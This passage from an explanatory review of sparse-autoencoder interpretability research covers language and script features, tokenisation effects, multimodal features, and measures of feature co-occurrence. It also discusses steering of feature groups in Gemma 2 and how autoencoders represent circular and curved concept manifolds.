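Entropy doesn't measure how often a feature is active overall. A feature active on 0.3% of Thai tokens and 0.02% of tokens in each of the other two languages would have the same entropy of 0.44. The researchers therefore required a feature to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the text examples in some language. They also excluded features that were active at least half as often in a second language. This last rule alone would allow a feature active on 20% of tokens in one language and 9% in each of the other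 14, even though its entropy is 2.68, almost the maximum.

Llama 3.2 1B had only 540 such features, out of about two million across all its layers. Most were in the middle and late layers, while features common to nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle ones. Features for the same language tended to be active together, so the researchers changed them as a group.

When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed a language's features, the model got worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on the others, though English was an exception. Activating the features could make the model write in the chosen language, but stronger steering also made more of the text incoherent. Qian and Scherrer's failure to switch the output to English is compatible with this result, because they changed a few features at one layer and one token, while Andrylie and colleagues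 changed features in many layers and at every token.

Counting active language features also identified the language of new texts almost as well as fastText, a standard tool. But some features were less specific than their names suggest. One "Turkish" feature also responded to verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

### Script, tokens and rare languages

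Features that seem specific to a language may instead respond to its script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by rewriting text from languages such as Hindi in the Latin alphabet. The words and their order stayed the same, but the language-specific features mostly changed, with an overlap between the two versions typically below 0.3. The features for the rewritten text also barely overlapped with those for English. Shuffling the words within sentences changed the features much less, especially for languages with distinctive scripts, where the overlap often exceeded 0.7.

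The separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters that could translate the rewritten text fairly well, so it isn't simply due to the models failing to understand the text. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models process different scripts in separate parts of their activation space. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they chose units that were active mainly in one language. A feature that responds to bridges in every script would have been excluded, so the results provide little evidence about whether such features exist.

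One of their causal tests also shows that a single measure can be misleading. In Llama 3.2 1B, they replaced the activations of neurons specific to Hindi in its native script with averages from English. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell to 31% of its normal value. The model had switched to writing English, so this drop was not the large improvement it appeared to be.

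Tokenisation can also distort comparisons. A tokeniser with few vocabulary entries for a language splits that language's words into many small pieces. More tokens give more features a chance to be active, which can reduce the measured overlap. If an English passage activates 200 features and its translation activates the same 200 plus 200 others, the overlap is only 50%.

von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, measured the effect of tokenisation by training 39 small models that differed in their languages and tokenisers. In each layer of the bilingual models, they checked how often a sentence's closest match in the other language was its true translation. For English and German, this share first reached 90% at layer 13 of 16 with a tokeniser built for 419 languages, and at layer 10 with one built for just those two. A difference in overlap in the early layers may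 therefore come from the tokeniser and not from the concepts the model has learned.

Counting shared tokens is a poor way to correct for this. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) points out that a simple count gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones, and that punctuation, mixed-language lines and unequal amounts of text distort the count. The same problems could affect counts of shared features. Shared tokens can't explain all sharing, though. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that mechanisms transfer best between similar languages, but that even between languages with no script in common, they transfer better than a control.

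A bridge feature may be inactive on text in a language with little training data because the model can't process the language well enough, or because the dictionary was trained on too little of it to detect the concept. When Qian and Scherrer prompted Gemma 3 4B to translate English into Kashmiri, a language identifier classified 91.8% of the outputs as Hindi. Researchers could first check whether the model can answer simple questions about the passages they are testing. If it can, they could look for the concept in the raw activations, without using the dictionary.

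### From text to images

Templeton and colleagues report that the features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions also respond to images, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. Since the dictionaries were trained only on text, the link between words and pictures must come from Claude 3 Sonnet itself.

Single neurons had shown similar behaviour earlier. In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and images of the written word "spider". All of these inputs were images, even the written word, so this comparison differs from testing a feature on both photographs and ordinary text.

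The CLIP study also showed why the images in such a test should not contain relevant writing. When the researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Similarly, a feature might respond to a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge because a sign in the photograph shows the bridge's name. A careful test would include photographs of the bridge without writing, photographs of similar bridges, and pictures of the name alone.

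In 2025, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on four vision-language models, including CLIP, that place images and captions in a common space. Most features were active mainly on images or mainly on text. But some image features and text features formed pairs that were active on matching images and captions and pointed in similar directions. A pair of features can therefore link a concept across images and text even when neither feature passes the test of responding to both.

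In 2025, Pach and colleagues tested whether image features affect the text a model writes. They trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's image encoder, which supplies the visual input for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Changing a feature in the image encoder changed what LLaVA wrote, but this doesn't show that LLaVA uses the same feature when it reads the corresponding word.

### Whether shared features mean shared knowledge

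The replacement and averaging experiments are good evidence that models can use the same representation of a simple concept in several languages, but they don't show that all of a model's knowledge is shared across languages. For example, French and Chinese prompts could activate the same bridge feature even if the model could recall the bridge's opening date only in French.

The amount of sharing also depends partly on the dictionary. A larger dictionary might split one bridge feature into an English one and a French one, just as the San Francisco feature split into several. The measured overlap would then fall even though the language model had not changed.

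Anthropic suggests that shared features may let Claude learn something in one language and apply it in another. Von Rad and colleagues tested a related idea by comparing bilingual models with models trained on one language, after both had seen the same amount of text in that language. Adding English improved predictions in French, made little difference in German, and worsened them in Arabic and Chinese. Better tokenisers brought the languages' representations closer together but hardly changed these results, with the average effect for each tokeniser within half a percentage point of the overall average.

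Von Rad and colleagues found that better tokenisation increased the sharing of individual facts. They identified neurons that helped a model recall a fact in one language, ablated them, and measured how much this harmed recall of the same fact in the other. So models can share more facts between languages without becoming better at predicting text overall. One possible reason is that most of what a model needs to predict ordinary text, such as spelling and grammar, differs between languages. The models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may have more capacity to learn a second language without getting worse at the first.

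## Finding groups of features that fire together

Templeton and colleagues suspected that they had to clamp features to extreme values because a feature is normally active alongside several related ones. To find these related features, researchers record where each feature is active in a large body of text, count how often each pair is active in the same place, and use the counts to group the features. Features can be active together without affecting the same outputs, so some researchers also ablate or steer the groups they find.

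### Measuring co-occurrence

Suppose researchers divide some text into 1,000 blocks. Feature A is active in 100 of them, feature B in 80, and both in 60. A co-occurrence table sets out the four possible cases:

| | B active | B inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A inactive | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Features A and B share 60 blocks. If they were independent, B would be active in 8% of A's blocks, the same as its overall rate, and they would share about 8.

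The Jaccard index divides the number of blocks where both features are active by the number where at least one is:

J = 60 ÷ (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5

Lindsey and colleagues applied the same ratio to pairs of translations instead of pairs of features, counting the features that the two translations share.

The phi coefficient also takes account of the 880 blocks where neither feature is active:

φ = (60 × 880 − 40 × 20) ÷ √(100 × 900 × 80 × 920) ≈ 0.64

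Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. It is 1 if the features are always active in the same blocks, about 0 if they are independent, and negative if they share fewer blocks than expected by chance.

The Jaccard index can be misleading for common features. Two unrelated features that are each active in 900 of the 1,000 blocks would both be active in about 810 of them by chance, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.82 but a phi of 0.

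Both measures can be low when a rare feature always accompanies a common one. Suppose a Golden Gate Bridge feature is active in 10 blocks, all of them among the 100 where a San Francisco feature is active. The Jaccard index is 0.1 and phi is 0.30. The overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared blocks by the number where the rarer feature is active, is 1. The choice of measure can therefore affect whether the two features are grouped together.

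Researchers can also group features without any text, by comparing their directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. These groups can differ from groups based on co-occurrence. For example, when a large dictionary splits a San Francisco feature into eleven, the new features point in similar directions, but the sparsity penalty makes the SAE less likely to activate several of them on the same token.

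### Comparing co-occurrence with direction

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the two kinds of grouping agree. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, with at most four blocks per document, and counted two features as co-occurring if both activated above 1 somewhere in the same block.

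They then grouped the features by spectral clustering. This method treats the features as a network, with co-occurrence scores as link strengths, and divides it into a chosen number of clusters so that most of the strong links fall inside clusters. With two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. They tried five measures of co-occurrence, including Jaccard and phi, and found the code and mathematics cluster with all of them.

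Spectral clustering always returns the number of clusters that researchers ask for, so these results don't show how many natural groups there are.

Li and colleagues compared the co-occurrence clusters with clusters of the same features based on the cosine similarity of their directions. With phi as the co-occurrence measure, agreement between the two sets of labels was 954 standard deviations above the level with shuffled labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence cluster from its direction. Its accuracy on held-out features was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

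These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the two groupings match. A standard deviation here is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, which is tiny with 16,000 features. Suppose two methods each split the features into halves. By chance, they would agree on about 50% of the features, give or take 0.4 percentage points. Agreement on 60% would be 25 standard deviations above chance, even though the methods disagreed about 40% of the features.

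The tests also can't distinguish separate clusters from a gradual change. If feature directions shifted smoothly from code to conversation, the classifier would still do far better than chance. Li and colleagues didn't ablate or steer the clusters either, so the results don't show that the model uses the features in a cluster together.

They left open why features that co-occur have similar directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained small autoencoders to compress and then rebuild lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text. When the autoencoders compressed each list to 200 numbers, words from the same category, such as sports, ended up with similar directions. Overlapping directions usually cause errors, but they can help when words often appear together. If "December"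 is in the passage, its direction adds to the reading for "Christmas", which is often there too. The clusters weakened when the autoencoders could use 800 numbers, but reappeared when training also penalised large weights, as language-model training often does.

These autoencoders don't predict text or use the words for anything else, so compression alone can produce similar directions for things that occur together. A match between co-occurrence and direction is therefore weak evidence that features have a joint function. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) could add to the effect, because hedging tilts the directions of features in small dictionaries towards concepts that often occur alongside them.

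### How counting can create false groups

Block length strongly affects the counts. Suppose two unrelated features are each active on a random 1% of tokens. Their Jaccard index is about 0.005 when activations are counted token by token. With 256-token blocks, each feature is active at least once in 92% of blocks, and the index rises to 0.86. Phi stays near zero in both cases.

In a 2024 study of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted features as co-active only when they fired on the same token. Most features were roughly independent, and a small fraction formed groups. Larger dictionaries had fewer and smaller groups. A whole dictionary can therefore divide into large clusters when researchers count co-activation over long blocks of text, even if few of its features are closely tied on individual tokens.

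Counting how often features fire on the same token can also mislead. In Gemma 2 2B, many features were active on the special token that marks the start of a text, which made them appear strongly related, so Clarke and colleagues excluded such tokens from their counts.

In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) counted the same features by sentence, paragraph, subchapter and chapter in a biology textbook. They treated a feature as present in a larger unit if it was present in any sentence of that unit, so two features could co-occur in a chapter without appearing in the same sentence. A sentence-level link suggests that the book discusses two ideas together, while a chapter-level link may mean only that they belong to the same broad subject.

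Two features can also have a high phi because both respond to the same subject. Suppose 100 of 1,000 blocks contain computer code. One feature is active in 60 of these and another in 50, and neither is active anywhere else. If they are independent within code, both are active in 30 blocks. Phi is then 0.52 across all 1,000 blocks, which looks like a strong relationship, but 0 within the 100 blocks of code. Researchers can check for this by recalculating phi within a single kind of text.

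Features for punctuation, formatting and general textbook language would link to almost everything, so Winnicki and colleagues filtered them out by comparing the biology book with textbooks on world history and geology. The remaining features formed regions that matched the book's chapters and subchapters. However, the filtering could favour features concentrated in particular chapters, so it may have created part of that match.

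The groups also depend on the threshold for linking two features. If researchers treat every chain of linked features as one group, features that never co-occur can end up together. Suppose feature A is active in blocks 1–100, B in 34–133, C in 67–166, D in 100–199 and E in 133–232. Each feature has a Jaccard index of just over 0.5 with the next, so a threshold of 0.5 puts all five in one group, although A and E share no blocks. Raising the threshold to 0.51 would leave no groups.

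Clarke and colleagues searched for a threshold that kept the largest group to at most 200 features, so the sizes of their groups partly reflect that limit. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the Leiden algorithm, which looks for sets of features with many links to each other and few to the rest. This algorithm is less likely to merge a long chain of features into one group, but its groups still depend on which links the researchers keep.

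Rare features cause a different problem. They can coincide by chance, and a dictionary of 16,000 features has about 130 million pairs in which this could happen. If two features are each active only in the same single block, their Jaccard and phi scores are both 1. Among 1,000 features that are each active in one random block out of 200,000, two or three pairs would coincide by chance. Balcells and colleagues warn that a correlation may be spurious if two features have been active together fewer than about ten times.

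### Groups that span several layers

Balcells and colleagues compared features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Small, using 10 million tokens of text. Many of the most strongly linked features were near-copies of each other. A feature for panic, for example, had a close match in each of the first six layers. Other links resembled logical rules. A feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two features in the previous layer were also active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names connected with Estonia.

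Ablating features in one layer had effects on features in the next that were only weakly related to the correlation between the two. Some researchers therefore group features by their effects. *ADAG* (2026), for example, describes a method that groups features by what influences them and what they influence.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the simpler approach of grouping features by their activations, but tested the groups by ablation and steering. They worked with Gemma 2 2B and a 16,384-feature SAE for each layer.

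The researchers began with short prompts, such as one that gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and ends with "The capital city of China is". In each layer, they kept every feature that was among the five most active on any token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations over the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. Next, they removed features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, since these tend to be generic. Each set of features that remained connected, directly or through other features, became a group.

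The prompt has only about 30 tokens, so a correlation of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If two features are active only on the word "China", their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly each one activates. The other countries in the prompt help exclude more general features. A feature for Asian countries that is equally active on three tokens, including "China", would have a correlation of about 0.56 with one active only on "China". But a feature for countries with more than a billion people would still reach 0.9, because no other country in the prompt would activate it.

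The activations alone can't establish what a group represents. Deng and colleagues ablated each group and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For most prompts, only two or three groups had a large effect.

### Replacing China with Nigeria

The prompt about China's capital produced one group that seemed to represent China and another that seemed to represent capital cities. Ablating either one changed the model's predictions for the next token:

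| Group ablated | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|
| None | Beijing (97%) |
| China | Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%), Rome (9.5%) |
| Capital city | "the" (12%), China (6.7%), Beijing (6.4%) |

The model still gave capital cities without the China group, but they were the capitals of other countries. Without the capital group, it gave a mixture of words, several related to China.

The researchers then ablated one group while amplifying another from a different prompt. To amplify a group, they raised each of its features by a fixed fraction of the highest activation they had recorded for that feature. They also reworded the prompt as a direct question, such as "What is the capital city of China?", without the three examples, so success couldn't depend on the exact wording they had used to find the groups.

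When they ablated the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model gave Nigeria's capital, Abuja, a probability of 87%. When they instead replaced the capital group with a language group, the most likely answers were "Mandarin" (35%) and "Chinese" (28%). Replacing both groups at once produced "English", the main language the researchers list for Nigeria.

Some replacements were incomplete. When the researchers changed a question about China's language into one about its currency, "Yuan" was the most likely answer, but with a probability of only 12%, and "Chinese" was still at 5.9%. When they tried to change the same question into one about Nigeria's capital, the most likely next token was "Lagos", which is Nigeria's largest city but not its capital.

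Eight of the ten country groups began in the first layer, while the groups for capitals, currencies and languages were in the last quarter to half of the network. The capital and currency prompts gave identical groups for China, which suggests that the China group doesn't depend on which fact is in the prompt.

### Success rates on three tasks

Deng and colleagues tested ten countries with three facts each, eleven English words with translations into three languages, and eight verbs with five transformations, such as past tense and first letter. They call the country or word the concept, and the fact, language or transformation the relation. A replacement succeeded if the model gave the correct answer for the new concept, the new relation or both.

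| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Success rates for verbs varied widely around the average. Switching to "first letter" worked in 81% of cases and switching to "capitalise" in 31%, but switching to synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never worked. Some verbs also seemed to lack a usable group. Replacing another verb with "possess" succeeded in only 6% of cases, and with "sink" in only 20%. When the researchers asked for the past tense of "break" or "hide" and switched the verb to "sink", the model answered "sought" or "slid", so the group used for "sink" might represent words beginning with "s".

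Deng and colleagues suggest that attention may handle relations like these, and that a group that promotes certain words can't represent synonyms because the right words differ for every verb. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't test it. The method may also have picked the wrong features for those relations.

The high success rates for countries are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers tried 20 steering strengths and reported the best result, without keeping some countries aside for a final test. Switching countries worked only in a narrow range of strengths. Success was 96% when they raised each feature by 10% of its highest activation, 54% at 20%, and 22% at 25%. Also, 12 of the 270 possible switches between countries required no change in the answer. For example, the main language is English in both the United Kingdom and the United States, so the model could pass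 that test by ignoring the steering.

The results carried over to a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, where the success rate on country facts was 93% for new countries, 97% for new facts and 92% when both were new. Changing the type of dictionary made more difference. With transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, steering on the translation task succeeded only about 27% of the time.

### Steering a group or a single feature

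Deng and colleagues tested whether groups were necessary by repeating the country task with only one feature from each group, the one whose ablation changed the model's predictions most.

| What they changed | New country | New fact | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| One feature from each group | 83% | 83% | 75% |

Single features did surprisingly well, but they failed about four times as often as groups when Deng and colleagues changed only the country, and two and a half times as often when the researchers changed both. The researchers conclude that groups of features represent these concepts together.

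Another possible explanation is that the China group consists largely of one concept repeated in many layers. The method's links always connect neighbouring layers, and SAEs in neighbouring layers often learn near-copies of the same feature. Changing that concept in every layer might work better than changing it in one, even if no different features acted together. A fairer test would compare the group with a single China feature whose copies are changed in every layer.

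Changing a group also usually moves the activations further than changing one feature, which can affect a comparison between the two. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show this in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with three features related to philosophy of mind, statements about being an AI, and wonder. Subtracting 500 units of one feature's direction left unrelated answers, such as recipes, intact, but subtracting 500 units of all three directions filled some of those answers with meaningless placeholders.

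The three directions were nearly perpendicular, so the combined change was about 955 units long, almost twice the length of the single-feature change. To match the overall distortion, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried larger changes along the single feature and along random directions. An automatic check found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers with the three features, but in only 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The kind of damage therefore depended on the directions as well as the size of the change.

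Deng and colleagues compared groups with single features but did not report a control that steered with equally large groups of unrelated features. Such a control would show how much of the groups' advantage comes from choosing the right features and how much from changing more of them.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) provides some independent support for the idea that concepts are spread over several features. In experiments that varied how strongly concepts were correlated, each feature corresponded to at most one concept, but each concept was spread across many features. Even so, steering a single feature generally affected many concepts, so steering a group that captures more of the intended concept could also cause more side effects.

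### Side effects and selection by hand

Deng and colleagues checked for side effects by ablating their groups and asking the model questions that should not depend on them. Within the same task, they left out questions about the concept and relation they had ablated. The model answered every question correctly without ablation, so any accuracy below 100% reflects damage caused by the ablation.

| Groups ablated | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
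|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The groups for countries and their facts were quite specific. The slight drop in translation performance may come from features that help with both countries and languages. Ablating the verb groups hurt performance on all three tasks, which is further evidence that those groups don't isolate particular verbs or transformations. These tests cover only short factual and word-based questions, so they wouldn't reveal damage to longer writing or reasoning.

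The computer found the candidate groups automatically, but the researchers chose which ones stood for each concept and relation. They first read the features' descriptions on Neuronpedia, but these often didn't help. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some groups for "beautiful" included features described as about Scotland.

For country facts, they instead chose groups by how ablating them changed the model's answers. For translation and verbs, they combined several groups that seemed relevant. For countries and translation, they then kept only the features that appeared across different prompts, but for verbs they used separate groups for each prompt, because this gave the best results.

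Choosing groups by their effects makes the success rates harder to interpret. If ablating a group makes the model name other countries' capitals, it is less surprising that the group is useful for switching countries. This choice didn't guarantee success, because the final test used differently worded questions and amplified groups as well as ablating them. But the results show how well the method works with help from researchers who already know the right answers. Deng and colleagues suggest an automatic rule, which would keep the features shared by the most influential groups across all prompts for a concept, but they haven't tested it.

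Removing common features also leaves the groups incomplete. In preliminary experiments, ablating features that are active on many tokens made the model's output incoherent, so the model depends on them. But leaving them in would connect unrelated groups.

### Finding similar patterns without a dictionary

Every method so far depends on an SAE, so a fault in its dictionary could affect all the groups. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for structure without an SAE in Pythia-14M, a very small language model. They made many small random changes to the model's weights while keeping it close to its trained state. For each token in its context, they measured how changes in the model's error on that token were related to changes in each attention head. This gave each token a list of numbers, one per head, which they call its susceptibilities.

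The model should predict tokens with similar susceptibilities in similar ways. Gordon and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens and found 510 clusters, which consist of tokens in context rather than features. The clusters often separated different uses of the same symbol, such as an asterisk for multiplication and one for formatting text. They also grouped different words with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would".

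The researchers then compared the clusters with SAE features from Pythia-70M, a larger model in the same family, because no suitable SAEs were available for the smaller one. They counted a feature as matching a cluster if it was unusually active on that cluster's tokens and had little activity on tokens from a random selection of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (51%) had a matching feature. This is evidence that some of the patterns SAEs find don't depend on how SAEs work.

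Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact figure. Their method puts each token in at most one cluster, while an SAE usually activates several features per token, so a real pattern could fail to match. The comparison also concerns individual features, so it doesn't directly test whether the groups found by counting are real.

Some of their clusters form larger networks that resemble feature groups. Web page code, for example, has separate clusters for the bracket that opens a tag, the tag's name, its attributes and the closing tag. Predicting a later part depends on the earlier ones. Features for these parts would be active on different tokens, so counting which features fire together on single tokens would miss the connection, but counting over longer blocks could find it.

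The clusters also remained recognisable in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Tokens from the same cluster still tended to have similar susceptibilities, while random sets of tokens did not. But when the researchers searched for clusters from scratch in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358, compared with 510 in the smallest model. They suggest that susceptibilities may be harder to estimate in larger models, or that those models may respond to more patterns at once, making the clusters less distinct.

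## What a group of co-firing features represents

Co-firing alone doesn't show what a group of features represents. In one account, the group jointly represents a value of a single continuous concept, such as a temperature or a colour. In another, the features active on a token are a list of separate properties, so the list for "yellow shovel" should contain everything on the list for "shovel", plus something for yellow. Under the first account, features for different temperatures should rule each other out, whereas under the second, compatible properties should add up.

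### Circles of days, months and years

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for concepts that need more than one direction. Two directions could represent two separate concepts, so the team required that no rotation of the plane formed by the directions could split it into two independent quantities, like latitude and longitude, or into alternatives that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A circle meets this condition because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position, however the circle is rotated.

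Researchers grouped the features of an SAE by cosine similarity, rebuilt the language model's activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes the rebuilt points formed. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and two others did the same for months and for years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. When the researchers ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 groups by how hard they were to split into simpler parts, the groups for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other shapes they could interpret, and didn't know whether such shapes are rare or their method was missing them.

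A model may represent the days of the week in a circle without using it. On 49 prompts like "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

To test whether the two larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues moved the circular part of the activation to another day's position and set the rest to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the layer's whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. The position on the circle is therefore enough for the calculation, although the model may normally use other information too.

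### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe how an SAE might represent such shapes. They call the shapes manifolds, by which they mean curves and curved surfaces with few dimensions. In their model, an additive mixture of manifolds, each active concept contributes one point from its own manifold, and the activation vector is the sum of these points:

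x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

For "a cold Monday", m₁ might be a point on a temperature curve and m₂ a point on the weekday circle. If every manifold is a straight line starting at zero, each point is a strength times a fixed direction, and the mixture is the usual sum of features. Bhalla and colleagues use the mixture as a working assumption and don't claim that language models satisfy it exactly.

A single number, the angle, gives a day's position on the circle, but the circle lies in a plane, so an SAE needs at least two features to reconstruct it. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and its centre lies 2 units along each of two perpendicular directions, A and B. The table shows three ways an SAE could represent the days.

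| Day | Capture: activations of A and B | Shattering: active feature | Dilution: active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3.00, 2.00 | Mon | Sat–Mon, Sun–Tue, Mon–Wed |
| Tuesday | 2.62, 2.78 | Tue | Sun–Tue, Mon–Wed, Tue–Thu |
| Wednesday | 1.78, 2.97 | Wed | Mon–Wed, Tue–Thu, Wed–Fri |
| Thursday | 1.10, 2.43 | Thu | Tue–Thu, Wed–Fri, Thu–Sat |
| Friday | 1.10, 1.57 | Fri | Wed–Fri, Thu–Sat, Fri–Sun |
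| Saturday | 1.78, 1.03 | Sat | Thu–Sat, Fri–Sun, Sat–Mon |
| Sunday | 2.62, 1.22 | Sun | Fri–Sun, Sat–Mon, Sun–Tue |

In capture, a few features span the whole shape. Features A and B are both active for every day of the week, and their relative strengths identify the day. Neither feature works as a label on its own, since B is almost equally active for Tuesday and Wednesday.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling, in which each feature covers only part of the shape. In shattering, the parts hardly overlap, so the features almost never fire together. In dilution, several redundant features cover each part. For example, a feature for Saturday to Monday and one for Sunday to Tuesday are both active on Sunday and Monday, but the Saturday-to-Monday feature is never active at the same time as one for Tuesday to Thursday.

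The sparsity penalty encourages tiling. Under an L1 penalty, A and B together add 5λ to the loss on Monday, while one feature pointing at Monday's position would add 3.6λ. The same holds for every other day, so an SAE with enough spare features lowers its loss by giving each day its own feature. Engels and colleagues had made a similar argument for expecting a circle to appear as a cluster of many features with similar directions.

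Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows if the reconstruction is accurate, the dictionary contains features that exactly span the shape's space, and any two directions in the dictionary overlap by less than 1/(2k − 1), where k is the number of dimensions in that space. For the weekday plane, the limit is one-third. The proof also replaces the SAE's one-pass encoder with a step-by-step method. It therefore shows that capture is possible with the right dictionary, but it does not show that training will find such a dictionary.

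### Finding groups whose members avoid each other

Methods that link features when they fire together would miss a shattered group, because features such as those for Monday and Tuesday almost never fire on the same token. The same is true of two unrelated rare features. Methods that group features by direction can also miss groups, because the features in a captured group can be perpendicular, and features for distant parts of a tiled shape can point in quite different directions.

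Bhalla and colleagues therefore use the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets. It ignores how strongly each feature fires and records only +1 for active or −1 for inactive. The probability of a whole pattern s of active and inactive features is proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent once the state of every other feature is known.

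With only two features, the coupling is a quarter of the logarithm of their odds ratio. If each feature is active on 10,000 of a million tokens and the two are independent, both will be active on about 100 tokens.

| Tokens shared | Phi | Coupling J |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.49 | 1.32 |
| 1 | −0.01 | −1.16 |

Phi, the correlation between two features' on/off patterns, barely distinguishes pairs that fire together less often than chance from unrelated pairs. The coupling shows these pairs almost as clearly as it shows pairs that fire together more often than chance.

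The Ising model can also remove indirect links, such as the high phi between two features that are active only in computer code but independent within it. If the dictionary has a feature that is active on all code, that feature accounts for the link, and the coupling between the other two falls to zero. Without such a feature, the misleading link remains.

Bhalla and colleagues find the couplings by fitting the model to predict each feature's state from the states of the others, with a penalty that keeps most couplings small. They then search for communities, which are sets of features with many strong links among themselves. They measure each link by the size of the coupling and ignore its sign, so features that strongly tend not to fire together also count as linked. Finally, they check whether each community's activations vary mainly along a few dimensions, as they should if the group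 represents one shape.

The size of the group and the signs of its couplings then suggest how the SAE represents the shape. A small group with mostly positive couplings indicates capture, a large group with mostly negative couplings indicates shattering, and a large group with a mix of both indicates dilution.

Avoidance is harder to detect when features are rare. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in 100,000 would share only one token in 10 billion, so finding no shared tokens among 500 million doesn't show that they avoid each other. It can help to look only at tokens where a broader feature is active. If a general weekday feature is active and each specific day accounts for a seventh of its activations, independent Monday and Tuesday features would share about 2% of those tokens, so finding no overlap there would be evidence of avoidance.

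### Results from artificial shapes and Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on data with known shapes. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation combined points from four manifolds chosen at random. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on this data and allowed between 3 and 25 features to be active at once.

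The SAE captured the shapes best when about four features could be active. With fewer, it shared features among unrelated shapes, and with many more, it covered each part of a shape with redundant features. This optimum is surprisingly low, because the average manifold needs between two and three features, so four manifolds would need about ten. The Ising couplings separated the shapes most cleanly with 8 to 16 active features. Decoding the feature groups identified from these couplings reproduced the original circles, spheres and other shapes.

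This data was easier than language because the researchers chose the four manifolds at random, so no two concepts tended to occur together. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the Ising model can separate features of the same concept from features of different concepts that often appear in the same text.

For language, the researchers studied layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B with five SAE designs. They wrote or collected text that varied along one concept at a time, such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different temperatures. The activations for temperature and age followed curves, those for days formed a circle, and those for years formed a spiral. The activations for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. When the researchers moved an activation gradually along one of these shapes, the model's answers also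 changed gradually.

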